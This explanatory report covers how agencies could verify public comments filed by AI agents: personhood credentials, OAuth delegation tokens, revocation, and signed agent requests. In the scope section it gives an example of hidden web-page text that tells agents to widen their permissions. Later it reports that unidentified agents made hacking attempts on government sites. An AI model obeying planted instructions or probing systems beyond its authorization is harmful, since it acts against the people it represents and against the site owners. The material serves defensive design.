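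*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) states that well-designed credentials of this kind prevent the issuer from building a record of where somebody uses them and prevent services from using them to profile that person. Porcelli reports that the Longfellow scheme can prove possession of an ordinary signed mobile document in under a second on a phone, with no change to how the state issues the document. However, the published version reveals at least one fact from the document, and the EU's reference wallet app does not yet enable such proofs.

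A proof can also reveal more than it seems to. "Adult resident of this district" describes thousands of people in a city but perhaps a dozen in a hamlet, and if the proof adds an age bracket, neighbors may well guess who the person is. The registry can also be out of date. Someone who moved away last month would still pass as a resident until the credential expired or the registry revoked it.

### World and AgentKit

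World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already issues something close to a personhood credential at scale. It launched in 2023, before the 2024 paper, and has since extended its system to AI agents. In the strictest of its three checks, a device called an Orb scans people's irises. The other two use a selfie or a government document, and each company that accepts World ID decides which check to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

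All the enrolment figures come from World or its investors. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) gave the company's count as about 13 million verified people. By April 2026 the company was reporting 17.9 million. Eightco (2026), an investor in World, said in July that more than 39 million people had joined the network, but that only "more than 18 million" of them had been to an Orb. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an agency that wants to count people. It also suggests that Orb enrolment slowed this year, since the earlier pace would have brought it to more than 19 million by July.

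About 1.1 million of the users counted in April were in North America, or fewer than one in 300 people there. A US agency that accepted comments only with a World ID would therefore turn away nearly everybody.

An agency would also have to say which check it meant. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains that only an Orb check earns the credential showing that someone is a unique person. Users who have not visited an Orb can prove their age or nationality with government documents, or pass a quick phone check, but neither option is intended to show that a person has signed up only once.

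WorldDAO explains that World's pseudonyms follow the formula above, using an application and an action in place of the docket number. The person can also bind a message to the proof. For a public comment, this could be the text or a short fingerprint of it, so that nobody could attach the proof to a different comment.

It is harder to check that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled. According to *BioBind* (2026), World's existing face check runs on the user's own phone. A draft alternative, still in beta at the end of October, would match faces on a sealed-off cloud server that sees the raw images. That might make the check harder to fool, but people would have to trust the server with their faces. Regulators have objected to World's data collection before. Fortune reported that by June 2025 Spain and Hong Kong had banned it and Germany and Argentina had investigated it.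 The company said it stores no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the holder's phone.

AgentKit, released in beta in 2026, is World's toolkit for showing that a verified person stands behind an agent. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that it connects to x402, a system that lets agents pay websites automatically. According to Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, the person passes the Orb check and then registers the agent's wallet address, a kind of public account number, in a blockchain registry called AgentBook. A website can then ask the agent for payment, proof of a unique person, or both. World later opened the toolkit to widely used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained.

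AlexaBlockchain reports that a website can keep one usage counter per person for each service it offers, so that all of a person's agents share one allowance. Ana's two agents would need to share an allowance in the same way on the pesticide docket. World designed AgentKit for free trials and purchases, but an agency could in principle set the allowance at one counted comment per docket.

Ana's privacy is less certain. If her assistant used the same wallet address on both dockets, the agencies could link her comments by comparing addresses, which would defeat the purpose of separate codes. She would need a different address for each docket, and the registry would have to hide that both are hers. World's pseudonym formula does not prevent the agencies from linking her comments, because the agent also shows its wallet address.

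### Vouching by an organization

A union, a university or a tenants' association already knows its members, and could sign a statement that a comment comes from one of them. The member would do little more than log in as usual. The agency would learn that an organization vouches for the commenter and, unless the system hides the issuer, which organization it is. That may reveal more than the member wants, since a proof from a mosque or a patients' group can suggest a person's religion or health even without a name.

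Technology companies are building something similar for the web. In June 2026, Mozilla announced PACT, a system that lets a browser carry anonymous proof that the user has, for example, an account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that an attacker can buy these for the same price as anybody else. A union membership that depends on having a job is presumably harder to get in bulk than a phone number, but the union has to check that its members have the job.

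Individuals can also vouch for each other, in what Adler and colleagues call a web of trust. A few people prove who they are by other means and then vouch for people they know, who can vouch for others in turn. Vouching can be good evidence that a person exists but is much weaker evidence that they have enrolled only once, because someone could get one credential through his colleagues and another through his chess club.

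The organizations most eager to vouch for commenters will often be the ones running the comment campaign. If the FCC had accepted signatures from the broadband group's contractors, their fake comments would have carried valid signatures. Those signatures would at least have shown which firm to investigate, something the New York Attorney General took years to establish.

An agency that catches an organization cheating can stop accepting its signatures. This prevents future forgeries but does not help much with comments already on file, because the agency can't tell which members were real. The agency could ask the organization to keep membership records, and could then contact a random sample of the people it vouched for, as in the survey described earlier but with working contact details. Vouching is probably most useful as a fallback for people who cannot obtain official identification,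 whom a later section discusses. For example, a homeless shelter can vouch for someone it knows who has no passport or fixed address.

### When a person has several credentials

Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* presents opposing views on whom to trust as an issuer. World holds that government digital identity cannot provide proper proof of personhood. Phil Windley, an identity specialist, thinks private schemes cannot supply the public foundation that digital identity needs. He wants states to endorse people's digital identities, under public rules about who may issue and revoke them and what happens when the system fails. World stands to benefit if people accept its argument, but a person who fears their own government has good reason to prefer another issuer.

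Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person. This gives people a choice of issuer, and losing one credential does not shut them out. But a person with three credentials has three secrets, which produce three different codes on the same docket. Porcelli gives the general rule that the number of times a person can appear is at most the sum of the limits set by the issuers the site accepts. If any of those issuers ignores its limit, there is no maximum.

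If the issuers are honest, the agency can still work out a range for the number of people who commented. Suppose it accepts credentials from the state, from World and from a union, and receives comments with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 different codes respectively. If nobody used two credentials, 10,000 people commented. If everyone with a World or union credential also commented with a state one, only 6,000 did. Reporting "10,000 verified commenters" would therefore overstate what the agency knows.

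Issuers could make it harder for one person to appear twice by checking with one another. If two issuers both enroll people by state ID card, each could privately check whether a card has been used at the other before issuing a credential. But some people choose one issuer because they want to avoid any contact with another. Alternatively, the agency could choose issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enroll only their own residents. This would work for a regional consultation, though anyone who counted as a resident of both states could still appear twice.

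### The dispute over anonymous comment

Supporters of verification point out that forgery also harms people who do write in, since officials may discount a genuine campaign if they suspect bots wrote it. Adler and colleagues add that anyone who dislikes the result of a consultation can blame it on AI, and a limit of one voice per person would make that accusation easier to answer. World goes further and argues that private proof of personhood reduces surveillance, because websites that can't recognize people will monitor them more closely.

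Defenders of anonymous comment worry about retaliation. A miner who reports a safety problem may lose her job if her employer finds out. The US Supreme Court gave this view some support in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". But the case concerned leaflets about a school tax, and the Court did not decide what an agency may ask of people who send it comments.

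A personhood credential is designed so that the miner's employer, the agency and the issuer cannot identify her from the code, even by working together. But she has to believe this before she writes, and someone who must scan a passport or an eye before criticizing the government may reasonably decide not to comment. Even with perfect cryptography, the issuer may know who has enrolled, a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics, and her internet connection might reveal her identity.

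Verification may not stay optional in practice, even if its supporters say it should be. Adler and colleagues describe how this could happen with AI agents. Once agents with trustworthy owners can easily prove that their owners are trustworthy, everyone becomes suspicious of the rest. They present this as an advantage. By the same logic, officials would distrust every unverified public comment, including the miner's letter.

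How much this matters depends on how the agency uses the comment. Inspectors can check the miner's report without her name, just as an agency could check the engineer's point about the emissions test. Only a count of supporters or opponents depends on verified people. An agency could therefore read and answer anonymous comments like any others but leave them out of the count. In federal rulemaking, anonymous commenters would lose very little because the count has no formal weight.

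Forged names call for a different rule. The agency could let people comment anonymously, since an anonymous comment uses nobody's name, and ask for proof only when a comment carries a name. A personhood credential would not be enough proof, because it does not show the holder's name. The agency would need a government credential that does, or confirmation from the person named.

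## Recording what the person authorized: delegation tokens

A government credential can confirm that a person is real, but it does not show that she agreed to a comment her AI agent filed. Suppose Lena Ortiz lives near a metal foundry. The regional air district has proposed new smoke limits and opened docket AQ-2026-31, with comments due by 5 p.m. on December 18, 2026. Lena wants her agent to file one comment on that docket before the deadline and do nothing else in her name. The district needs a record of this permission that it can check when the comment arrives, because asking people afterwards worked badly in the South Coast case.

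### Why sharing a password is impersonation

Lena could give the agent her password for the district's website, but the agent would then have all her rights there, and the site could not tell the two apart. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a technical standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for passing permissions between computer systems, calls this impersonation. The word does not imply fraud here, since Lena agreed. But if the agent also withdrew one of her older comments, the log would record it as her action, and she would struggle to prove otherwise.

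Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. The site identifies it as an agent that represents Lena and has only some of her rights.

Replacing the password with a token does not necessarily turn impersonation into delegation. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent may replay the token a service gave to the user, in which case the service still cannot tell who is acting. Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation with a time limit or a single use. A token limited in this way might be enough for a district that only wants to know whether Lena agreed, but it would not show later whether she or the software had made a mistake.

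Services often log an agent's requests as if the user had made them, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. Agents that click through web pages like a person are the hardest case, because they bypass the permission checks that services build for software. A delegation token only helps if the website gives the agent a way to present it.

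### The three tokens in South and colleagues' design

Most proposals for delegation tokens start from OAuth 2.0, the system apps use to request permission to do things like read your calendar. Suppose a traveler wants an online calendar to fetch her itinerary from an airline. She approves this at an authorization server that the airline trusts, and the server gives the calendar service an access token. The calendar service never receives her airline password, and it can keep fetching the itinerary while she is offline. OpenID Connect adds sign-in to OAuth. A company such as Google acts as the OpenID Provider, checks who the user is and issues an ID token with information about her.

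South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extended this to AI agents. In Lena's case, their design would work as follows:

1. Lena signs in to her OpenID Provider, which issues her ID token. This is no different from an everyday login.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, and the agent gets an agent-ID token. The company that supplies the agent could do this in the background when she sets it up. The token contains at least a unique identifier for the agent, a subject for the next section.
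3. She signs a delegation token, which sets out what the agent may do and until when. It also contains references to the other two tokens, such as a hash (a short code calculated from the contents) of each.

The service that receives the tokens checks that all three are valid and that the references match. Somebody who got hold of Lena's ID token could not pair it with a different agent, because the hash in her delegation token would not match.

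In this design, Lena signs the delegation token herself, whereas in ordinary OAuth the server signs it. To sign, she needs a private key and a safe place to keep it, and the district needs a way to verify that the key is hers. If the server signs instead, Lena only has to log in and click, but the district has to trust the server's record that she did, and a dishonest server operator could fake consent for everyone with an account.

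South and colleagues acknowledge some drawbacks. People may have to sign in separately for each service their agent uses. The OpenID Provider also takes part in every exchange, so it could record which services each person's agent uses. If Lena's email company is her provider, it could learn that she comments on foundries, which it might not need to know. Using a different pseudonym for each service and sharing fewer logs would reduce the problem but make the system more complicated.

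### The subject and the actor

The token exchange standard has a simple way to record both identities. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Lena, and an actor token, which represents the agent. If the server agrees to the delegation, it returns a new token with two fields:

- **sub** (subject) identifies Lena, whose rights the agent is using.
- **act** (actor) identifies the agent that is using them.

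If the agent sends only Lena's token, the server has no actor to record and the result can only be impersonation. Lena's token may contain a **may_act** field, which identifies who is allowed to become the actor. The server can use this field to refuse a different agent that presents her token.

Services do not use these fields consistently. According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), many leave out the actor and infer it from the client ID, the number an app receives when its developer registers it. This fails when a company registers one app and runs thousands of agents behind it, because they all share the same client ID. McGuinness proposes always including the actor and labeling its type, so that a service can tell an AI agent from a human assistant.

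### Lena's token, field by field

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person could approve a specific action. If the air district used this method, the agent would first draft the comment and ask the district's authorization server for permission to file it. The server would reply with a link for Lena's approval. She would open the link, sign in, read the docket number and the full text of the comment, and click "approve". The agent would keep checking with the server until it issued the token.

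The token might contain the following (the values are invented, and real codes are much longer):

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | The district's authorization server | Tells the district whose public key to use |
| Subject (sub) | Lena's account | Identifies the principal |
| Actor (act) | Agent 7731 | Identifies the delegate agent |
| Agent's key (cnf) | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Stops anyone else from using a copied token |
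| Audience (aud) | The district's comment service | Stops use at another agency |
| Action | File a public comment | Rules out withdrawing or editing comments |
| Docket | AQ-2026-31 | Rules out other proposals |
| Text fingerprint | 9b41 | Ties the permission to the text Lena read |
| Uses | 1 | Limits the agent to one comment |
| Issued (iat) | December 16, 7:40 p.m. | Start of the permission |
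| Expires (exp) | December 18, 5 p.m. | End of the permission |
| Token number (jti) | 58-2207 | Lets the district spot a second use |
| Consent record | What the page displayed, how Lena confirmed and when | Evidence if she later disputes the comment |
| Signature | Made with the server's private key | Shows that nobody has changed the other fields |

The fields with a short code in brackets already have an agreed meaning, but the district would have to define the others. Jones and colleagues let each service define what a scope means, and *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry structured details such as a docket number. If Lena preferred to comment anonymously, the subject could be the process-specific pseudonym from the previous section instead of her name.

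The text fingerprint comes from a one-way function like the one behind the docket codes, so changing a single comma changes it completely. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a working prototype in which the fingerprint covers the whole request, including the tool, operation, target and content. The design also requires a fixed rule for turning a request into data before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, a difference no reader would notice, such as another style of quotation mark or line break, could cause a mismatch. The district would need to publish a rule like this that also covers attachments.

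When the comment arrives, the district's system could run these checks:

1. The signature is valid and comes from an issuer the district trusts.
2. The audience is the district's comment service.
3. The token has not expired.
4. The agent can prove that it holds the private key matching the one in the token. Many OAuth tokens lack this protection and work like cash, for whoever holds them.
5. The action and docket in the token match what the agent is trying to do.
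6. The fingerprint of the text received matches the fingerprint in the token.
7. Lena has not revoked her permission.
8. Nobody has used this token number before. If so, the system records the number and files the comment in a single step.

The use check should come last, because otherwise an attempt that fails another check could use up Lena's only permission. The system should look up the number and record it in a single step, because two copies of the comment might arrive at almost the same moment. If it recorded the number even slightly later, both copies could pass. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the identity company ChainIT, describes the same problem in payments, where two requests read the same balance and together exceed the limit.

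Four kinds of misuse would then fail at different points:

| What the agent sends | Check that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's comment, on docket AQ-2026-32 | Docket (5) | She authorized AQ-2026-31 only |
| The same comment again on December 17 | Token number (8) | The district has already recorded 58-2207 |
| Lena's comment at 5:02 p.m. on December 18 | Expiry (3) | The token ended at 5 p.m. |
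| Her comment with an added claim that the foundry bribed an inspector | Text fingerprint (6) | The new text gives a different fingerprint |

Some of these checks would also reject honest mistakes. If the connection drops just after the agent files, the agent may not receive confirmation that the comment got through and may send it again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) identifies such retries as a general difficulty. The district could respond to an identical second attempt with the original receipt, without filing the comment again. If the district extends the comment period by a week, Lena's token still expires on December 18, and the agent has to ask her again. The fingerprint check would reject a corrected spelling mistake just as it would the bribery claim, because it detects that the text has changed but not whether the change matters.

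Each token can be used only once, but Lena could approve a second comment and get a second token. If the district wants to count people, it still needs her account or her pseudonym for the docket.

### Standing permission or approval of each text

If Lena would rather not approve every comment, she could instead give her agent a token with standing permission to comment on any air district docket about the foundry during 2027. That token would have no text fingerprint, a later expiry date and perhaps a limit of ten uses.

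The district could check the dockets, the dates and the number of comments, but not whether Lena agreed with what the agent wrote. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note that delegating a power to an agent does not establish that any particular request is authorized. This is a big gap for public comments, because the submission consists entirely of its words. A campaign could put the sweeping opt-in from the North Carolina pipeline case into a token, and every signature would still be valid.

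Standing permission suits other filings better. A benefit claimant might let her agent report her working hours each month from her payslips, since she would gain little from approving the same form every time. The benefits office can confirm that the agent reported hours and did not change her bank account, and it can compare the hours with her employer's figures.

The two can also be combined. In Blackburn and colleagues' payment design, an agent acts alone within preset limits, but a person must approve the exact transaction if the payee is new or the sum is over the limit. Similarly, Lena could let her agent send routine records requests by itself but insist on reading anything that will appear in public under her name.

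She can do this away from her computer. In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the authorization server sends a request to her phone with a short explanation from the agent, and the agent does other work until she answers. South recommends this method for agents that run for hours or days after the original instruction. People read such requests less carefully as they get more of them, a problem that a later section covers.

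### Taking permission back

On December 17, Lena hears that the foundry has agreed to install filters and no longer wants to comment. The agent already has a valid token, so she tells the authorization server to revoke it, and the server marks number 58-2207 as cancelled. The district will refuse the comment if it checks the token with the server before filing. If it checks only the signature and expiry date, it will accept the comment, because revocation doesn't change the token itself.

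Asking the issuer every time requires its server to be working when the comment arrives, possibly in the last hour before a deadline, and lets the issuer see where people use their tokens. The district learns nothing new if it runs the server itself, but a technology company acting as the issuer would.

As with personhood credentials, a short lifetime can replace revocation. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends short-lived tokens for agents. The server would store Lena's approval and issue a ten-minute token when the agent was ready to file. If she changed her mind, the server would not issue another. Her approval might be much older than the token, so Liu and colleagues suggest that services set a maximum age for consent records.

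Revocation is harder when the agent has already passed its permission to another agent. The token exchange standard creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first does not cancel the second unless somebody has built a system to do so. South calls this problem largely unsolved and describes two partial remedies. One is the Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for an identity provider to notify other services of changes, such as a user withdrawing an agent's access. The other is to limit the number of times an agent can use its permission, as Lena did with the strictest possible limit of one comment, which reduces the damage the agent can do if revocation comes late.

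None of this affects a comment the district has already filed. To withdraw it, Lena would have to use whatever procedure the district has for that.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

Lena's agent might delegate parts of the job to specialized agents, for example one that translates her notes from Spanish and another that fills in the district's form. The form-filling agent needs permission to file only this one comment, and the translator doesn't need permission to file anything. In general, a sub-agent should never have more authority than the agent that delegated to it.

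Token exchange can record who was involved. The server puts the form-filling agent in the actor field and nests Lena's main agent inside it, and a longer chain adds more layers. The district must base its decision on the current actor alone, and Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors as information only. *Bounded Agents* (2026) objects that recording a chain does not reduce the powers at each step, and OAuth does not require any reduction.

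*AIP* (2026) goes further and claims that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. This seems wrong, since the nested actor fields can record it, although a server may leave them empty. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a system for companies that adds a layer at every step and signs the result. *AIP* is more convincing when it says that only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token, so an agent has to request a narrower token from the server to give a sub-agent less power.

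Liu and colleagues build the reduction into that request. The main agent signs a record of what it is delegating, and the server checks that the sub-agent's permissions are a subset of the main agent's before adding its own signature. This check is easy when the permissions are a list of dockets and a number of uses, but it could be much harder when they are complicated conditions, because the server has to verify that no possible request would pass the new conditions and fail the old ones.

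Some token formats let the agent do the narrowing itself, without contacting a server. One of these, the macaroon, dates from 2014 and uses a chain of codes. The server starts with a secret key K, and H is a one-way function:

**code 1 = H(K, "file on docket AQ-2026-31")**

**code 2 = H(code 1, "text 9b41")**

**code 3 = H(code 2, "before 5 p.m. on December 18")**

Lena's agent receives the list of three conditions and code 3, but not K or the earlier codes. To restrict its form-filling sub-agent to the next ten minutes, it adds that condition to the list, calculates code 4 from code 3, and passes on the new list and code 4, but not code 3. The sub-agent can add more conditions in the same way. To remove the time limit, it would have to work backwards from code 4 to code 3, which the one-way function prevents. The server knows K, so it can recalculate the chain from the list of conditions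 and check whether the final code matches.

Anyone who can check a macaroon in this way can also create one. *AIP* therefore describes macaroons as suitable within a single organization where everyone who checks them is trusted. A newer format, the Biscuit, uses public-key signatures instead, so an outside agency can check a token without being able to forge one. *HDP* (2026) similarly proposes a single token that carries the full delegation history and that a service can verify offline. But tokens that can be verified offline are hard to revoke.

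Even with narrowed tokens, Lena could end up with two comments on the docket. If her agent gives restricted copies of her token to two sub-agents, each copy allows one comment, so the district has to count both against the original token number. *Bounded Agents* adds that permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that may both read Lena's medical records and file public comments could publish her asthma diagnosis, even though each step was within its scope.

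### Turning plain instructions into scope

Lena would probably give her instructions in ordinary language, not as token fields. She might say, "Tell the air district I support the smoke limits, but don't mention my asthma." South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn an instruction like this into formal rules, which the user reviews and corrects before ordinary software enforces them. In their example, a user lets an agent work on the files about one project but not on financial folders, and the model lists the specific folders the agent may and may not open.

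They recommend relying mainly on limits on resources (which files, accounts or services the agent can reach) because software can enforce these reliably. Limits on tasks are harder to define. Lena's token has fields for the district, the docket, the action and the number of comments, but not for "support the smoke limits" or "don't mention my asthma". The district's system cannot check those two instructions, and a model that checked them might misread a sentence about "breathing problems on our street". Lena can check both herself if she reads the text before approving it.

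The translation can also go wrong without anyone noticing. South and colleagues warn that users may miss small errors when they review the rules, especially long ones. An attacker might also plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads, to trick the model into requesting wider permissions. A page about the foundry might contain hidden text telling agents to file on three other dockets. According to Zhou and Zhang's survey, information that an agent finds along the way may influence its decisions but should not give it new authority. The agent can therefore use the page's facts about smoke, but it still has permission for only one docket.

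Several designs therefore treat the language model as the part most likely to fail. Liu and colleagues assume they can trust the software around the model but not the model itself. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that no input can make it reveal them. The surrounding software holds Lena's token and attaches it to the filing, and the model only writes the text and requests the action. This protects the token from theft, but the model could still write a bad comment that Lena approves without reading.

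### Verifiable credentials and payment mandates

The verifiable credentials introduced at the start could replace OAuth tokens as the record of Lena's permission. According to South and colleagues, the district could then check a credential without going through a central OpenID Provider, and Lena could reveal only the facts the district needs. But OAuth and OpenID Connect already have well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one recipient, and developers would have to rebuild much of this for credentials. South and colleagues expect systems to combine the two by putting detailed credentials inside ordinary OAuth tokens.

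A credential about Lena and a permission from Lena are different things, even if both use the same format. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, keeps them apart. A credential might confirm that she lives in the district, while a separate "delegation grant" records what her agent may do. The combined check has five inputs:

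**Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false**

C is the set of credentials, π is proof that the agent controls the right keys, Δ is the chain of delegation grants, P is the receiving body's policy and S is current revocation information. The result is true only if every part passes, so a valid residence credential would not make up for a missing grant. The design is conceptual, but separating credentials from grants is useful because they change at different times. For example, Lena can cancel her agent's permission and still be a resident.

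The closest parallel to Lena's token comes from online shopping. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol as of October 2025. The protocol uses signed records called mandates. An Intent Mandate states the shopper's general instruction, such as buying running shoes for under $100. Once the agent finds a pair, the shopper approves that purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If the shopper authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate.

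An Intent Mandate is a kind of standing permission, and a Cart Mandate corresponds to approval of the final text. But letting the agent create the Cart Mandate itself would be riskier for comments than for shoes. A computer can check that a pair of shoes costs less than $100 and is the right size, but it has no equally reliable way to check that a comment expresses Lena's opinion. A mistaken purchase is also easier to correct, because a shopper can usually return the shoes, while a district may already have relied on the comment.

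### Standards, drafts and prototypes in late 2026

The basic parts of Lena's token are well established, but the parts specific to AI agents mostly aren't. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit a draft. An individual draft has no official backing and expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

| Part | Status |
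|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Standards in wide use |
| Token exchange, including the subject and actor fields | Published IETF standard, at the "Proposed Standard" level |
| Verifiable credentials | Published web standard |
| OAuth 2.1, an update of OAuth 2.0 | IETF working-group draft |
| Guidance from Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by an IETF working group and continued under a new name |
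| Proposals from Liu and colleagues and McGuinness | Individual drafts |
| The three-token design from South and colleagues | Research proposal |
| Request fingerprints from Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | Prototype that implements part of the design |

Some draft standards are already in use. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* still listed OAuth 2.1 as a draft this year, but the Model Context Protocol, a popular way to connect AI models to outside tools, already relies on it. Other drafts have not advanced so far. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed letting an app name the specific agent requesting permission, so that the user could approve that agent and the server could check its identity, but the draft expired in February 2026.

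Engineers also disagree about whether agents need new extensions to OAuth 2.0. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, find fundamental mismatches between OAuth 2.0 and the way agents work, and want new extensions. Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, provides consent, narrower permissions and protection against stolen tokens using existing parts of OAuth, without adding new token fields. Kumar's approach looks sufficient for one comment on one docket, because one server can issue the token and one agency can check it. Chen and colleagues have a stronger case when several agents work across several organizations, where South also thinks existing methods fall short.

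Even with a finished standard, the air district would have to choose which issuers to trust, define the docket field and publish its rule for fingerprinting text. If every agency did this differently, Lena's agent would need a new format for each one, so a shared format for public comments would probably help more than another general protocol. A later section covers whether agencies admit submissions from agents at all, which is a matter of law and policy.

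## How websites identify agents, and whether they may refuse them

The token in Lena's example identifies her agent as number 7731. If an agent arrives without one, the air district's staff have to guess from ordinary web traffic whether the visitor is a person or software.

### What the website receives

When someone opens a web page, their browser sends a request from an internet address, which usually points to a particular network and a rough location. The request includes a line of text called the User-Agent, which gives the browser's name and version. If the person has logged in, it also includes a cookie, a code the site issued at login to recognize the session. Many sites also run scripts that record things like typing speed and mouse movements.

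An agent that works inside Lena's own browser uses all of these as she does. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post, describes the usual arrangement, in which software in the browser reads the page and sends the content to a model on the operator's servers. The model returns instructions, such as which button to click, and the browser carries them out. An agent with Lena's cookies looks like her to the site, just as it would with her password. If it didn't have the cookies, the site couldn't distinguish it from an agent running on a stranger's computer.

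Other agents run on the operator's servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer (Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). Its requests would normally come from a data center, where few people browse. But people who use a VPN or a workplace network can also appear to be in a data center, and thousands of the operator's customers may share a few IP addresses. An operator that wants to avoid detection can send its traffic through home internet connections, as some companies that copy websites in bulk already do.

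In Lena's case, the district might have the following in its log:

| | Lena herself | Agent in her browser | Agent on the operator's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet address** | Her home | Her home | Usually a data center |
| **Browser name** | Chrome | Often Chrome | Whatever the operator chose |
| **Login** | Her account | Her account | Her account, if she logged in there |
| **Behavior** | Uneven typing, pauses | Often fast and regular | Often fast and regular |

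Only the last row distinguishes Lena from the agent in her browser. It is weak evidence because an operator can slow its agent down, and people who use dictation software or a screen reader can also produce unusual patterns.

### Unidentified agents on government websites

A recent investigation by Transluce, a research group that studies AI behavior, shows how hard it is to work out afterwards who sent an agent. The group found traces of agents making aggressive use of government websites in the US and Canada. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to one US Department of Education site in June. The agents seemed to be looking for public statistics, although there were failed hacking attempts against that site and a Canadian one. The investigators found no case in which the agents obtained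 information that wasn't already public.

None of these agents carried an identifier that led to a responsible party, so the investigators had to rely on indirect clues. The data that agents sought from the Department of Education matched a question in a published test of web research skills. More than 10,000 of the requests also contained a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI. But anyone can run a published test or add such a tag. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the hacking attempts in the Canadian requests to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled earlier activity they had attributed to the company.

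The agents sent these requests through a public web archive, so a government administrator who looked up the sender's address would presumably have found the archive. The investigators could reconstruct what happened only because the archive kept copies. These agents were collecting data, not filing anything in a citizen's name, but an agency would have the same trouble tracing an unidentified agent that submitted comments.

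### Names that agents give themselves

The simplest remedy is for an agent to put its own name in the User-Agent line. This helps a site that wants to count its automated visitors, but it doesn't prove who sent the request, because any program can put any name there, including "Chrome".

Browsers have misdescribed themselves for decades, often for defensible reasons. Chrome's User-Agent string contains the names of Mozilla and Safari because many sites used to check for particular names and gave unfamiliar browsers a worse page. Educated Guesswork points out that Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers built from the same code as Chrome, often present themselves as Chrome for the same reason. A false name is therefore poor evidence that an agent's operator intends to deceive.

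A site can use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of the site that particular bots, identified by their declared names, should avoid. In August 2025, Amazon used this file to restrict agents and crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. The file is advisory, so it stops only bots whose operators choose to obey it.

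Some operators also publish the internet addresses their bots use, so a site can detect a request that uses a bot's name but comes from a different address. This check does not work for an agent in Lena's browser, because its requests come from her home internet address.

### Signed web requests

A cryptographic signature provides much better evidence of the sender. Web Bot Auth, which began as an IETF draft in 2025, applies an existing standard for signing web requests to bots and agents. OpenAI adopted this approach for ChatGPT's agent that year. For Lena's comment, it would work like this:

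1. The operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent contacts the air district, the operator's software signs selected parts of the request, including the district's web address and the times when the signature starts and expires.
3. The request tells the district where to find the public key.
4. The district fetches the key and checks the signature.

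The signature shows that somebody with the operator's private key made the request. It covers the district's address, so nobody can reuse it at another agency, and it soon expires. A one-time number, like the one in Lena's token, can prevent reuse before then. The signature connects the operator to the visit, but not to the comment's text unless the operator chooses to sign a fingerprint of that text as well.

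The signature does not show which customer gave the instruction. The operator's agents may sign every comment with the same key, whether the customer is Lena or somebody pretending to be her.

Signing also suits servers better than browsers. If an operator put the same private key in every copy of its browser, somebody would eventually extract it and could sign as any copy. Giving each copy its own key would limit the damage, but a key that never changes would let websites recognize the same person everywhere, which process-specific pseudonyms are meant to prevent.

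A valid signature makes it easier for a website to admit an agent but also easier to block it, so an operator that expects a refusal has little reason to sign.

### Registries and identifiers for agents

A valid signature from "example-agents.com" is of limited use to an official who has never heard of the company. A registry would let the official look up the key and find the operator's legal name, a contact for complaints and perhaps a description of what its agents do. World's AgentBook is a registry that connects an agent's wallet address to a verified person rather than a company. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, keeps a list of agents whose signatures it recognizes and lets its customers set rules for them.

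How much a registry entry proves depends on what the registrar checked. If the registry accepts any working email address, an entry shows little more than that someone filled in a form. Requiring company documents provides better evidence but may exclude a student who wrote her own agent. If many agencies relied on the same private registry, its owner could in practice decide which agents can deal with the government.

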